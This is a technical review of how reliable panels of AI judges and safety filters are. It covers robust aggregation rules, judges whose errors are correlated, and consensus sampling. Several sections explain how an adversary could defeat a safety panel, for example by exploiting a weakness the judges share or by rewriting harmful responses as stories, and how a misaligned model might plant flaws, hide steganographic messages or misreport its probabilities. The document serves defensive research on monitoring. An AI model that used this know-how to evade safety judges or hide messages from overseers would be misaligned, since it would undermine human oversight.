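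Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean's bias has no upper limit at any rate of corruption, but their proof allows corrupted scores to fall arbitrarily far outside the scale. If scores stay between 0 and 4, corrupting a fraction a of them shifts the expected mean by at most 4a. At 30% corruption, that is 1.2 points, which is still a serious error. The real judges in the study rarely scored outside the scale, and their scores on HelpSteer 2 ranged from −1 to 4.

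Unreadable outputs made up 0.6% of outputs on HelpSteer 2, none on UltraFeedback and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of items. The software can detect these failures, so a simpler remedy than the geometric median is to leave the failed judge out instead of recording zeros, as the panel in *Do Encoders Suffice?* does. A robust rule is more useful against scores that are wrong but look normal, such as top marks for everything.

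### Many of the panels were past their breakdown point

A panel of three can tolerate only one corrupted judge under the geometric median. When judges fail independently at a rate of 30%, 21.6% of such panels have two or three corrupted members. Larger panels do better at any rate below 50%:

| Corruption rate | Majority corrupted, 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
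| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These panels help explain why the two rules performed so similarly on zeros and inverted scores. All the corrupted judges on an item return the same wrong score, so when two of three judges are corrupted, the geometric median moves all the way to that score, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way. This is a more likely reason than Acharya and colleagues' explanation that these kinds of corruption leave the mean unchanged, since replacing scores with zeros lowers it.

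To see the size of this effect, suppose that honest judges return the true score and corrupted judges all return the same wrong score, a distance D away. At a corruption rate of 30%, the RMSE is 0.40D for the mean and 0.46D for the geometric median. The geometric median has the lower RMSE only when the corruption rate is below one sixth. The paper leaves unclear which rule did better on zeros and inverted scores. It says in one place that the geometric median was always better, and in another that the difference was within 0.3 in either direction.

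With random extremes, two corrupted judges rarely return the same scores, so the geometric median often stays close to the one honest judge. Suppose there are five attributes, each with a true score of 2, and honest judges are exactly right. At a 30% rate, the RMSE per attribute would be about 0.40 for the geometric median, 0.63 for the mean and 0.70 for the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of each attribute separately. In this example, the two medians differ only on panels with at least two corrupted judges. An adversary who controlled two judges would presumably make them agree, which would remove the geometric median's advantage.

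The study also tried panels of one to four judges and found that accuracy stopped improving at three. That is partly because a panel of four still tolerates only one corrupted judge. The fifth judge would have increased the tolerance to two, but the test stopped at four. (Acharya and colleagues also argue that judges' errors are too similar for larger panels to help much.)

### Simpler rules: the coordinate-wise median and trimming

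Acharya and colleagues use an example to show why the coordinate-wise median isn't good enough. The true score is (2.5, 2.5), with each attribute scored from 0 to 5. Three honest judges give scores close to this, and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). They point out that 0 and 5 are each plausible on their own, so a rule that checks one attribute at a time can't detect the corruption.

The coordinate-wise median still gives the right answer. The four scores on the first attribute are 0 and three numbers close to 2.5, so their median is close to 2.5, and the same is true of the second attribute. This method doesn't need to identify the corrupted judge. As long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, the median on each attribute stays between the lowest and highest honest scores.

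For a panel of three with one corrupted judge, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians have the same worst case. Whatever the corrupted judge returns, neither median can be farther from the midpoint of the two honest scores than those scores are. The geometric median can still be closer, as in the earlier example with scores of (2, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 5). There the honest midpoint is (2.5, 2.5), the geometric median is (2.79, 2.79) and the coordinate-wise median is (3, 3).

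The tests on real judges include only the mean and the two medians, although the paper also says that its experiments compare the geometric median with the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean appears in one simulation with artificial scores, where Acharya and colleagues set the amount of trimming to half the corruption rate. This left many corrupted scores in the average, so the trimmed mean was bound to do badly.

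With three judges, discarding the highest and lowest score on each attribute leaves only the middle one. This trimmed mean is the same as the coordinate-wise median, so the tests on real judges cover it indirectly. But Acharya and colleagues define trimming as discarding the points farthest from the mean. On a panel of three, this rule would drop one judge and average the other two. In the example above, it would drop (5, 5) and return exactly (2.5, 2.5), which is better than either median. Acharya and colleagues object that trimming requires a guess at the corruption rate, but a panel of three leaves little to guess, since dropping two judges would leave only one. The study doesn't test this rule on real judges, so its average performance is unknown.

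### Rating errors and safety decisions

All three data sets measure the quality of responses rather than their safety, and none of the experiments uses a blocking threshold. This matters because a rule with a lower RMSE can make worse blocking decisions.

Suppose three judges score harmful items 0.6 when honest and 0 when corrupted, each is corrupted 30% of the time, and the filter blocks at 0.5 or above. The mean has a lower RMSE than the median (0.24 versus 0.28), but it lets through 66% of harmful items, while the median lets through 22%. One corrupted judge is enough to pull the mean down to 0.4, whereas the median falls below 0.5 only if at least two judges are corrupted. The mean has the lower RMSE because its errors are smaller, but many of them are still large enough to change the decision.

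Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, measured decisions directly. In their setting, several organizations each keep their own model. For each item, every organization sends a central server a probability for each possible class, and the server chooses the class with the highest combined probability. Fewer than half of the organizations are corrupted, and the corrupted ones can differ from one item to the next.

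A corrupted member can return any probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot return enormous values. An earlier defence called COPUR lacks this protection because it works with raw scores, which have no upper limit. In one test, attackers reduced COPUR's accuracy almost to chance just by multiplying their scores by larger numbers.

### Decision margin and disagreement

Dhasade and colleagues first show that a good estimate of the honest average can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose one member gives three classes the probabilities (1, 0, 0), another gives (0, 1, 0) and a third gives (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). The average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first class wins. An estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is within 0.01 of this average for every class, but it selects the second class.

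They then prove a condition under which corruption can't change the decision. It applies to a trimmed mean that discards the f lowest and f highest of the n probabilities for each class. The decision margin M is the lead of the top class over the second in the average of all the members' uncorrupted predictions. The disagreement σ is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities, for whichever class they disagree about most. With up to f corrupted members, the decision is safe if

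M > 2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ, where κ = (6f/(n − 2f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

The margin has to be more than 5.6 times the disagreement when 4 of 17 members are corrupted, and more than 9.9 times when one of three is. If a filter has two classes, harmful and harmless, and its members give a harmful item a 0.9 probability of being harmful on average, the margin is 0.8. The panel of 17 is then safe if its disagreement is below 0.14, and the panel of three if its disagreement is below 0.08.

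This condition is stricter than necessary. If 17 honest scores are evenly spread between 0.6 and 0.9, the margin is 0.5 and the disagreement is about 0.092, so the condition narrowly fails. Yet four corrupted members can't change the decision, because the trimmed mean always stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, which are all above 0.5. In experiments, Dhasade and colleagues found fewer mistakes as the margin grew relative to the disagreement, as the theorem predicts.

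An operator can't calculate the condition for a live item, because it depends on what the corrupted members would have returned if they were honest. It is more useful for choosing judges. Training or prompting judges to agree more closely on clear cases increases a panel's tolerance without changing the rule or adding members, as long as their shared answer is right.

### Accuracy when four of seventeen members are corrupted

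Dhasade and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of photographs and one set of news stories. They divided the training data unevenly among the members, and the members disagreed more when the division was more uneven.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the *rival-class attack*, each corrupted member puts all of its probability on the most likely wrong class. In the *gradient attack*, the corrupted members search step by step for the most damaging probabilities. The last row shows results for DeepSet-TM, a learned rule.

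| Rule | Very uneven data: no attack | Rival-class | Gradient | Less uneven data: no attack | Rival-class | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77.9% | 44.5% | 25.8% | 81.4% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.0% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% | 69.0% | 54.8% |
| Geometric median | 73.7% | 48.3% | 23.8% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0% | 49.6% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 67.1% | 54.1% |
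| DeepSet-TM | 77.7% | 56.7% | 38.6% | 80.8% | 68.0% | 57.0% |

The median of a 17-member panel reaches its breakdown point when nine members are corrupted, but four were enough to cause large losses under every rule. The losses were much greater when the honest members disagreed more. The rival-class attack lowered the geometric median's accuracy by 25 points when the data was very uneven and by 14 points when it was less uneven.

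The geometric median was about four points better than the mean against the rival-class attack, but the coordinate-wise median was better still. On the very uneven data, the geometric median was no better than the mean against the gradient attack. It did much better against cruder attacks. With moderately uneven data, when corrupted members put all their probability on the class to which the group gave the lowest probability, the geometric median was 75.4% accurate and the mean 66.6%. The failures in the RoPoLL experiments are more like these crude attacks, because none of them targets the point where a decision changes.

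Using a median instead of the mean also hurt performance more here than on the rating panels. With very uneven data and no attack, the coordinate-wise median was 13 points less accurate than the mean. This is probably because only a few members had seen many examples of some classes, and a median ignores a confident minority even when it is right. A safety panel could have the same problem if only one or two judges can recognize a particular kind of harm.

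The gradient results for the mean are hard to explain. A corrupted member does the most damage to a mean by putting all of its probability on the strongest wrong class, which is essentially the rival-class attack. The gradient attack therefore shouldn't lower the mean's accuracy by a further 14 to 19 points, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. The rival-class figures are probably the safer basis for comparing the rules.

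### A learned aggregation rule

DeepSet-TM passes each member's probabilities through the same small neural network, takes a trimmed mean of the outputs, and uses a second network to turn that mean into a decision. Dhasade and colleagues trained the networks on labelled examples while simulating corrupted members with the gradient attack.

With moderately uneven data, DeepSet-TM's accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks was 4.7 to 22.2 points higher than that of the best simple rule, depending on the data set. Most of that lead came from the gradient attack, which DeepSet-TM was trained against. Without that attack, the lead fell to between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and the coordinate-wise median was the best simple rule on all three data sets.

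DeepSet-TM has a clearer advantage without an attack. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the mean's, while the coordinate-wise median lost 4 to 13 points. But DeepSet-TM needs labelled data similar to the items it will be used on, and the theorem about margins and disagreement doesn't cover it. Its robustness is known only for the attacks that Dhasade and colleagues tried.

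## Panels whose members make the same mistakes

The *RoPoLL* experiments corrupted each judge independently at random. Real judges often fail on the same items, probably because they were trained on similar data and the same kinds of input are hard for all of them. The panel's vote can then be wrong even without an adversary, and an adversary who finds one weakness may gain several votes at once.

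### Condorcet's theorem and its independence condition

The usual argument for adding judges goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, above one half, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The accuracy of a majority vote then rises with the number of judges and approaches 100%. If each judge is right 67.5% of the time, a panel of three is right 75% of the time, a panel of nine 87%, and a panel of 101 more than 99.9%.

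Judges are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that one judge is wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. If all the judges make identical mistakes, a panel of 101 is right 67.5% of the time, the same as a single judge.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where a real panel falls between these extremes. The panel's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI data set and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

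Kohli scored each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' scores. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time overall, but at this correlation, when one judge is wrong, a given second judge is also wrong about 59% of the time.

The *effective number of votes* converts the correlation into a panel size, using a formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. If n judges have errors with the same variance v and the same pairwise correlation c, the variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. For m independent judges, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

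m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

Nine judges with a correlation of c = 0.391 provide 9/4.128, or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges already provide about 1.95. Adding more judges at this correlation can't raise the number above 1/c, or 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. Some of these errors are debatable, because 36 of the 51 items were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

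The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label at three levels of difficulty, and then simulated votes that were independent within each level. The simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. (This is higher than the 87% for a yes-or-no vote because wrong votes can split between two labels.)

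Kohli repeated the test on three other data sets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, AlphaNLI's task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench's is to choose the better of two responses.

| Data set | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
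| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because Kohli used the correct answers to pick that judge. On MNLI, the average judge was right on 67.5% of items, so the panel would still help an operator who didn't know which judge to choose.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

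### Models from different companies also share errors

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same family than between two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60 between their errors. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

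Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger group of models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the effect for accurate models, since two models that both gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

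In a yes-or-no filter, two judges who are both wrong about an input must give the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. Kohli measured this rate, but Kim and colleagues' main figures don't show it.

Other recent panels had similar problems:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best model was 90.5% accurate, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
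- *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) took 16 votes from a single model on the outcome of each of many commercial experiments. The 16 votes were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones.
- *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed panels were less accurate than independence would predict, even when the judges came from different families.
- *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that strong models answering medical questions tended to fail together, and with high confidence.

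A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions, each with three different prompts. The 21 votes had an error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. This comparison is somewhat biased in the panel's favor, because 89% of the labels were accepted on the basis of its vote, so a judge who disagreed with it on those items counted as wrong. However, a person who checked 100 of the panel's unanimous decisions found no mistakes. On MNLI, 9.1% of unanimous decisions were wrong. Product descriptions usually leave less room for interpretation than MNLI's sentence pairs, which may be why unanimous decisions about them were more reliable.

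### The tolerance left on each item

Flipping a majority vote of nine nominally takes five corrupted judges, but it takes fewer when some of the others make honest mistakes. Kohli's vote counts are enough to calculate this number for each MNLI item. The table shows how many votes an adversary who had seen all nine would have had to overwrite for a wrong label to win outright. The last column is for nine independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time and whose wrong answers are split equally between the other two labels.

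| Overwritten votes needed | Items out of 1,000, Kohli's panel | Items out of 1,000, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already wrong) | 280 | 55 |
| 1 | 65 | 102 |
| 2 | 107 | 241 |
| 3 | 98 | 326 |
| 4 | 160 | 247 |
| 5 | 290 | 29 |

The nominal figure of five was correct for only 29% of items. On 28%, the adversary needed no corrupted votes at all.

When judges tend to be right together and wrong together, more items fall at both ends of the table and fewer votes are close. An adversary who could overwrite three votes would therefore have succeeded on 55% of items against Kohli's panel, compared with 72% against the independent one. An adversary who could overwrite only one vote would have succeeded on 35% against Kohli's panel and 16% against the independent one. Correlation does the most harm when there is little or no tampering, which is the case most of the time.

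### One weakness can corrupt several judges

These counts apply when an adversary must corrupt each vote separately. An adversary who writes the text that the judges read can corrupt several votes at once if several judges share a weakness.

Suppose nine judges fall into groups of four, three and two. The members of each group share a weakness, and a text that exploits it makes all of them miss a harmful item. The filter blocks by majority, so the adversary needs five judges to miss the item. Exploiting any two of the weaknesses achieves this, because even the two smaller groups add up to five. If a judge outside the group of four would have missed the item anyway, exploiting that group's weakness is enough.

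Changing the threshold makes one kind of forced error harder to cause and the other easier. If three flags are enough to block, a forced pass takes seven corrupted judges, so the adversary must exploit the weaknesses of the two larger groups. But if similar weaknesses can trigger false alarms, exploiting the weakness of either of those groups is enough to force a block. The n + 1 limit for k-of-n votes still applies, with weaknesses in place of judges. For three weaknesses, the number needed to force a pass and the number needed to force a block add up to at most four.

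Shared weaknesses also make ordinary failures more common. Suppose each weakness affects 20% of harmful items, independently of the others. Each judge then misses 20% of harmful items, and the majority vote misses 10.4%, compared with about 2% if all nine judges erred independently.

An operator may not know which judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's correlations show that company names are a poor guide, and safeguards with very different designs can also share a weakness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines seven safeguards around a single model, including a separate classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal activations, and a filter that uses altered copies of the prompt. An input that moves the model away from its usual safe behaviour could make several of them fail at once, because they all protect the same model. The same concern applies to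 OutGuard, whose classifiers all read the activations of one model.

### Effective votes are not a breakdown count

If all nine judges on a panel with 2.18 effective votes would correctly flag a harmful item, an adversary still has to overwrite five votes to change the verdict, however correlated the judges' errors are on other items. The effective number of votes measures how much information the panel provides on average, not how many votes an adversary must change or how many weaknesses they must find.

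Two panels can even have the same effective number of votes and different breakdown counts. In the panel with groups of four, three and two, 10 of the 36 pairs of judges share a weakness, which gives an average correlation of 0.28 and 2.79 effective votes. A panel in which five judges share one weakness and the other four each have their own gives the same figures, because 10 of its 36 pairs also share a weakness. But an adversary has to exploit only one weakness to defeat this second panel, instead of two for the first. If each weakness comes into play on 20% of harmful items, the second panel misses 20% of them and the first misses 10.4%.

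An operator who knew about the group of five could combine its members into a single vote, leaving five votes in total. The adversary would then need to exploit three weaknesses instead of one. But an adversary who could take over individual judges would need only three judges instead of five, because the four judges outside the group would each have one of the five votes. Whether combining the votes is better depends on which kind of attack is more likely.

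A panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than each of its members when their errors are only mildly correlated. Suppose three judges are all right on 40% of items and exactly two are wrong on the other 60%, with each pair equally likely. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. The correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.17, which gives the panel 2.25 effective votes. Kohli saw a milder version of this on MNLI, where six of the nine judges each lowered the panel's accuracy, so that removing any one of them raised it.

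Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found the reverse case, in which decisions improved but the effective number of votes did not. The panels judged computer code, and adding evidence from running the code against tests made no measurable difference to the effective number of votes. But the panels made more mistakes on items decided by a single vote, which are the only items where replacing one vote can change the decision. Replacing a vote on 16.2% of items raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Relying on the tests alone gave 87.6%.

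*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels that check facts. It estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and checks those "accept" decisions again against outside evidence. This addresses a case that Shu's method can't, because a unanimously wrong panel never produces a close vote.

### RoPoLL's bound for correlated panels

In *RoPoLL*, scores from pairs of the 13 judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. These figures overstate how much the judges share errors, because two perfect judges would also give highly correlated scores.

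Acharya and colleagues also used a second measure, which is more relevant to the geometric median. They recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a fixed distance of the reference scores, and calculated the correlation between judges in these yes-or-no results. It was between 0.45 and 0.53 on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, depending on the distance. By Kish's formula, a panel of three therefore has between 1.45 and 1.58 effective judges.

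The paper extends its error bound to correlated panels. The limit on the error stays the same, but the probability that it holds is now at least

1 − 1/(β² × N_eff),

where N_eff is the effective number of judges and β is the same safety allowance as in the original bound. Since β is less than 1/2, β² is always below 1/4. For the guaranteed probability to be above zero, N_eff must therefore be greater than 4, even if no judge is corrupted. A panel of three can't reach this, even with perfectly independent judges. With 1.58 effective judges, the formula gives a probability of at least −1.5, which guarantees nothing.

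Adding judges wouldn't help either, because at a correlation of 0.45 the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The bound can guarantee anything only if the correlation is below 0.25.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the bound breaks down for panels of three, although they call it "non-trivial" elsewhere in the paper. They suggest the bound would be useful for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2. But such a panel has at most 4.4 effective judges, and β = 0.2 requires more than 25. The geometric part of their argument still holds, so the geometric median is close to the truth whenever enough judges are close to it. But the bound doesn't establish how often that happens on a correlated panel.

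### Can a better aggregation rule help?

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the nine votes differently. One method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Another gives more weight to judges that were accurate on a separate set of labelled items. Across the four data sets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

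The study's figures don't fully support Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can fix it. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. An operator would need labelled items to find that judge, but one of the methods Kohli tested also used labels.

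The CARE method (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate shared errors from real quality without any labels. It assumes that two kinds of hidden factor influence the judges' scores: the true quality of the response, and *confounders*, such as length or writing style, that sway many judges in the same direction.

1. It collects the scores of all the judges on many items and computes the inverse of their covariance matrix. This shows which judges' scores still move together after accounting for the rest.
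2. It splits this matrix into S − L. S has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. L has a simple structure and represents the hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. It takes the strongest factor in L as quality and treats the others as confounders.
4. It weights each judge according to how strongly their scores reflect the quality factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles labels and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores are roughly independent once the hidden factors are known, and recovers those factors from how the groups' scores vary together.

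An early version of the work, *From Many Voices to One* (2025), reported up to 25% less aggregation error, and the 2026 paper raises this to 26.8%. The higher figure comes from UltraFeedback, where CARE had an average error of 0.623, compared with 0.851 for a majority vote. A plain mean of the scores had an error of 0.686, so CARE's error was 9% lower than the mean's.

Two of the 12 data sets concern safety. In one, the judges label comments as toxic or not, and in the other they choose the safer of two responses.

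| Method | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on the safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Mean | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Best other method | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| CARE, score version | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9% | 73.1% |

The score version made 28% fewer errors than a majority vote on toxic comments, but slightly more when picking the safer response. An operator without labels would struggle to know which version to use.

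Comparing percentages overstates the conflict between CARE's results and Kohli's, because the two studies measure improvement differently. Kohli's best stable result closed 11% of the gap, a gain of 0.8 percentage points on AlphaNLI, or 7% fewer errors than the majority vote. CARE's larger gains came from panels of 11 to 20 small models, which may have had stronger biases to remove. Kohli expected CARE to face the same limit as other methods but did not test it.

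No rule can reliably correct an error that makes every judge score a harmful item like a harmless one. CARE is also vulnerable when a shared mistake affects the judges' scores more than quality does, because step 3 would then treat the mistake as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to guard against this.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE-Tensor on wrong answers containing short texts known to fool judges. Depending on the text, a majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, and CARE-Tensor accepted 0% to 50%. This is encouraging because the same text had evidently affected many judges at once. But every answer in the test was wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. CARE's theory also assumes that the scores follow its statistical model, so it provides no breakdown point for an adversary who chooses some of the scores.

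### Two audits of safety judges

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks other than safety, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges of harmful responses against 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset of 2,746 responses, balanced between harmful and harmless, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's.

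These figures come from unusually difficult cases, so they don't describe how the judges perform on ordinary traffic. The auditors asked people to label only responses that a fifth judge had already classified as harmful, since most of the rest were plain refusals. People considered just 22% of the labeled responses harmful, so the audit provides more evidence about false alarms than about harmful responses that judges miss.

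The auditors averaged the judges' scores and found no clear relationship between the averages and human ratings. They also measured how much the judges agreed on each type of harmful request, and found that on several types the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

In the audit, three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been the same on those responses.

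The auditors collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. A majority vote is wrong on all of them, even with no judge corrupted. If these responses came from the same balanced subset of 2,746, they make up 35% of it. With four independent judges, each 55% accurate, at most one would be right on about 24% of responses.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how a change of style affects safety judges. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses in different styles while keeping their meaning. People gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but the judges did not, especially when the responses were rewritten as stories.

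| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

One change made three of the four judges worse, although it was not designed to fool them. There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's increase of ten percentage points comes from five responses. A formal news style had a smaller effect, and bullet points made little difference.

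The effect on a panel depends on whether the judges miss the same responses, so individual miss rates can only give a range. Suppose a filter blocks a response when at least three of these four judges flag it. Based on their miss rates, it would miss between 0% and 18% of the original harmful responses, and between 10% and 50% of those in story style. A filter that blocks a response when any judge flags it would miss at most 2% in either style, because at least one judge missed only a single response. But it would also block at least 18% of the harmless responses in story style, since Llama Guard 3 alone flagged that many.

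## Consensus sampling: releasing only outputs that several models would produce

A panel of judges can block a harmful output only if enough of its members recognize the harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for harms that no judge could recognize. For example, a misaligned model could plant a security flaw in a program or hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (*steganography*). Results in cryptography and computer science show that no examiner, however capable, can reliably detect all such flaws and messages by examining the output.

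Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same response. A language model's probability of producing an exact response is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, so an operator can take a response from one model and calculate how likely each other model was to produce it. A picture with a hidden message may be far more likely under the model that hid the message than under any other. A response that several models would produce with similar probability is probably safer, even if nobody knows which models to trust.

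This approach also discards good responses that only one model would produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the one outstanding model could also be the malicious one. A corrupted input here is a whole model, and the adversary can choose any probability distribution over its responses.

### The median of the models' probabilities

Kalai and colleagues begin with a simple rule that takes the median of the k models' probabilities for each possible response, then rescales these medians to add up to 1. If most of the models are safe, each median stays within the range of the safe models' probabilities, as with judges' scores.

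The rescaling is a weak point. Its effect depends on the safe models' *overlap*, which is the sum, over all possible responses, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives the response. Overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if no response is possible under all of them. The chance that the median rule produces an unsafe response is at most

(the sum of the safe models' chances of an unsafe response) / overlap.

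Suppose two safe models each give one unsafe response a probability of 0.01, and a corrupted model gives it a probability of 1. If the two safe models are identical, the unsafe response has a median probability of 0.01 and the other medians add up to 0.99, so the risk stays at 1%. But if the safe models never word a harmless response in the same way, every harmless response has a median of 0, because at least two of the three models never produce it. The unsafe response is then the only one with a nonzero median, so rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

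The median rule is also impractical, because there is no known way to sample from it efficiently.

### The algorithm

Consensus sampling solves both problems by allowing *abstention*, which means returning no output. The operator chooses s, the number of models they assume to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
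2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that response.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Release the response with a probability equal to this ratio.
5. If the response isn't released, start a new round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The ratio can't exceed 1, because the average of the lowest values is never above the average of all of them. If every model gives a response the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always releases that response. For the unsafe response in the example, with s = 2, the ratio is 0.01/0.34, or about 3%.

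The reported probabilities have to match how each model actually generates its responses. A corrupted model that chose its own responses and reported false probabilities for them could pass the test, and Kalai and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. An operator can guard against such a model by drawing each token from its stated probabilities and checking that those probabilities add up to 1.

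### The proof of the risk bound

The algorithm's *risk* is the probability that it releases an unsafe response to a given prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that this risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

1. The chance of drawing a particular response in one round is the average of all k models' probabilities for it.
2. The algorithm releases the response with a probability equal to the ratio in step 3. Multiplying the two cancels the average of all k, so the chance of drawing and releasing the response in one round is the average of the s lowest probabilities.
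3. Any group of s models, including the s safest, gives the response an average probability at least as high as that.
4. Adding up over all unsafe responses, the chance that one round releases something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest models.
5. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times this average.

The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe or which responses are harmful. The bound also holds however little the models overlap.

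The same reasoning gives exact figures. Let Z be the chance that a round releases anything at all. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and its risk is

(chance that one round releases an unsafe response) × (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z.

In the example with two identical safe models and s = 2, the unsafe response contributes 0.01 to Z. If each safe model gives a harmless response probability p, the two lowest probabilities are p and 0, which average p/2. The harmless responses therefore contribute half of 0.99, or 0.495, and Z is 0.505.

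| Method | Risk | Abstention | Unsafe share of released responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| s = 2, R = 1 | 1% | 49.5% | 2% |
| s = 2, R = 5 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2% |
| s = 1, R = 1 | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| s = 1, R = 5 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 100% |

Extra rounds make the algorithm answer more often, but they don't change the mix of responses it releases. With s = 2, about 2% of released responses are unsafe whatever R is. Resubmitting a prompt after an abstention has the same effect as raising R, so a small R is effective only if the operator also limits retries.

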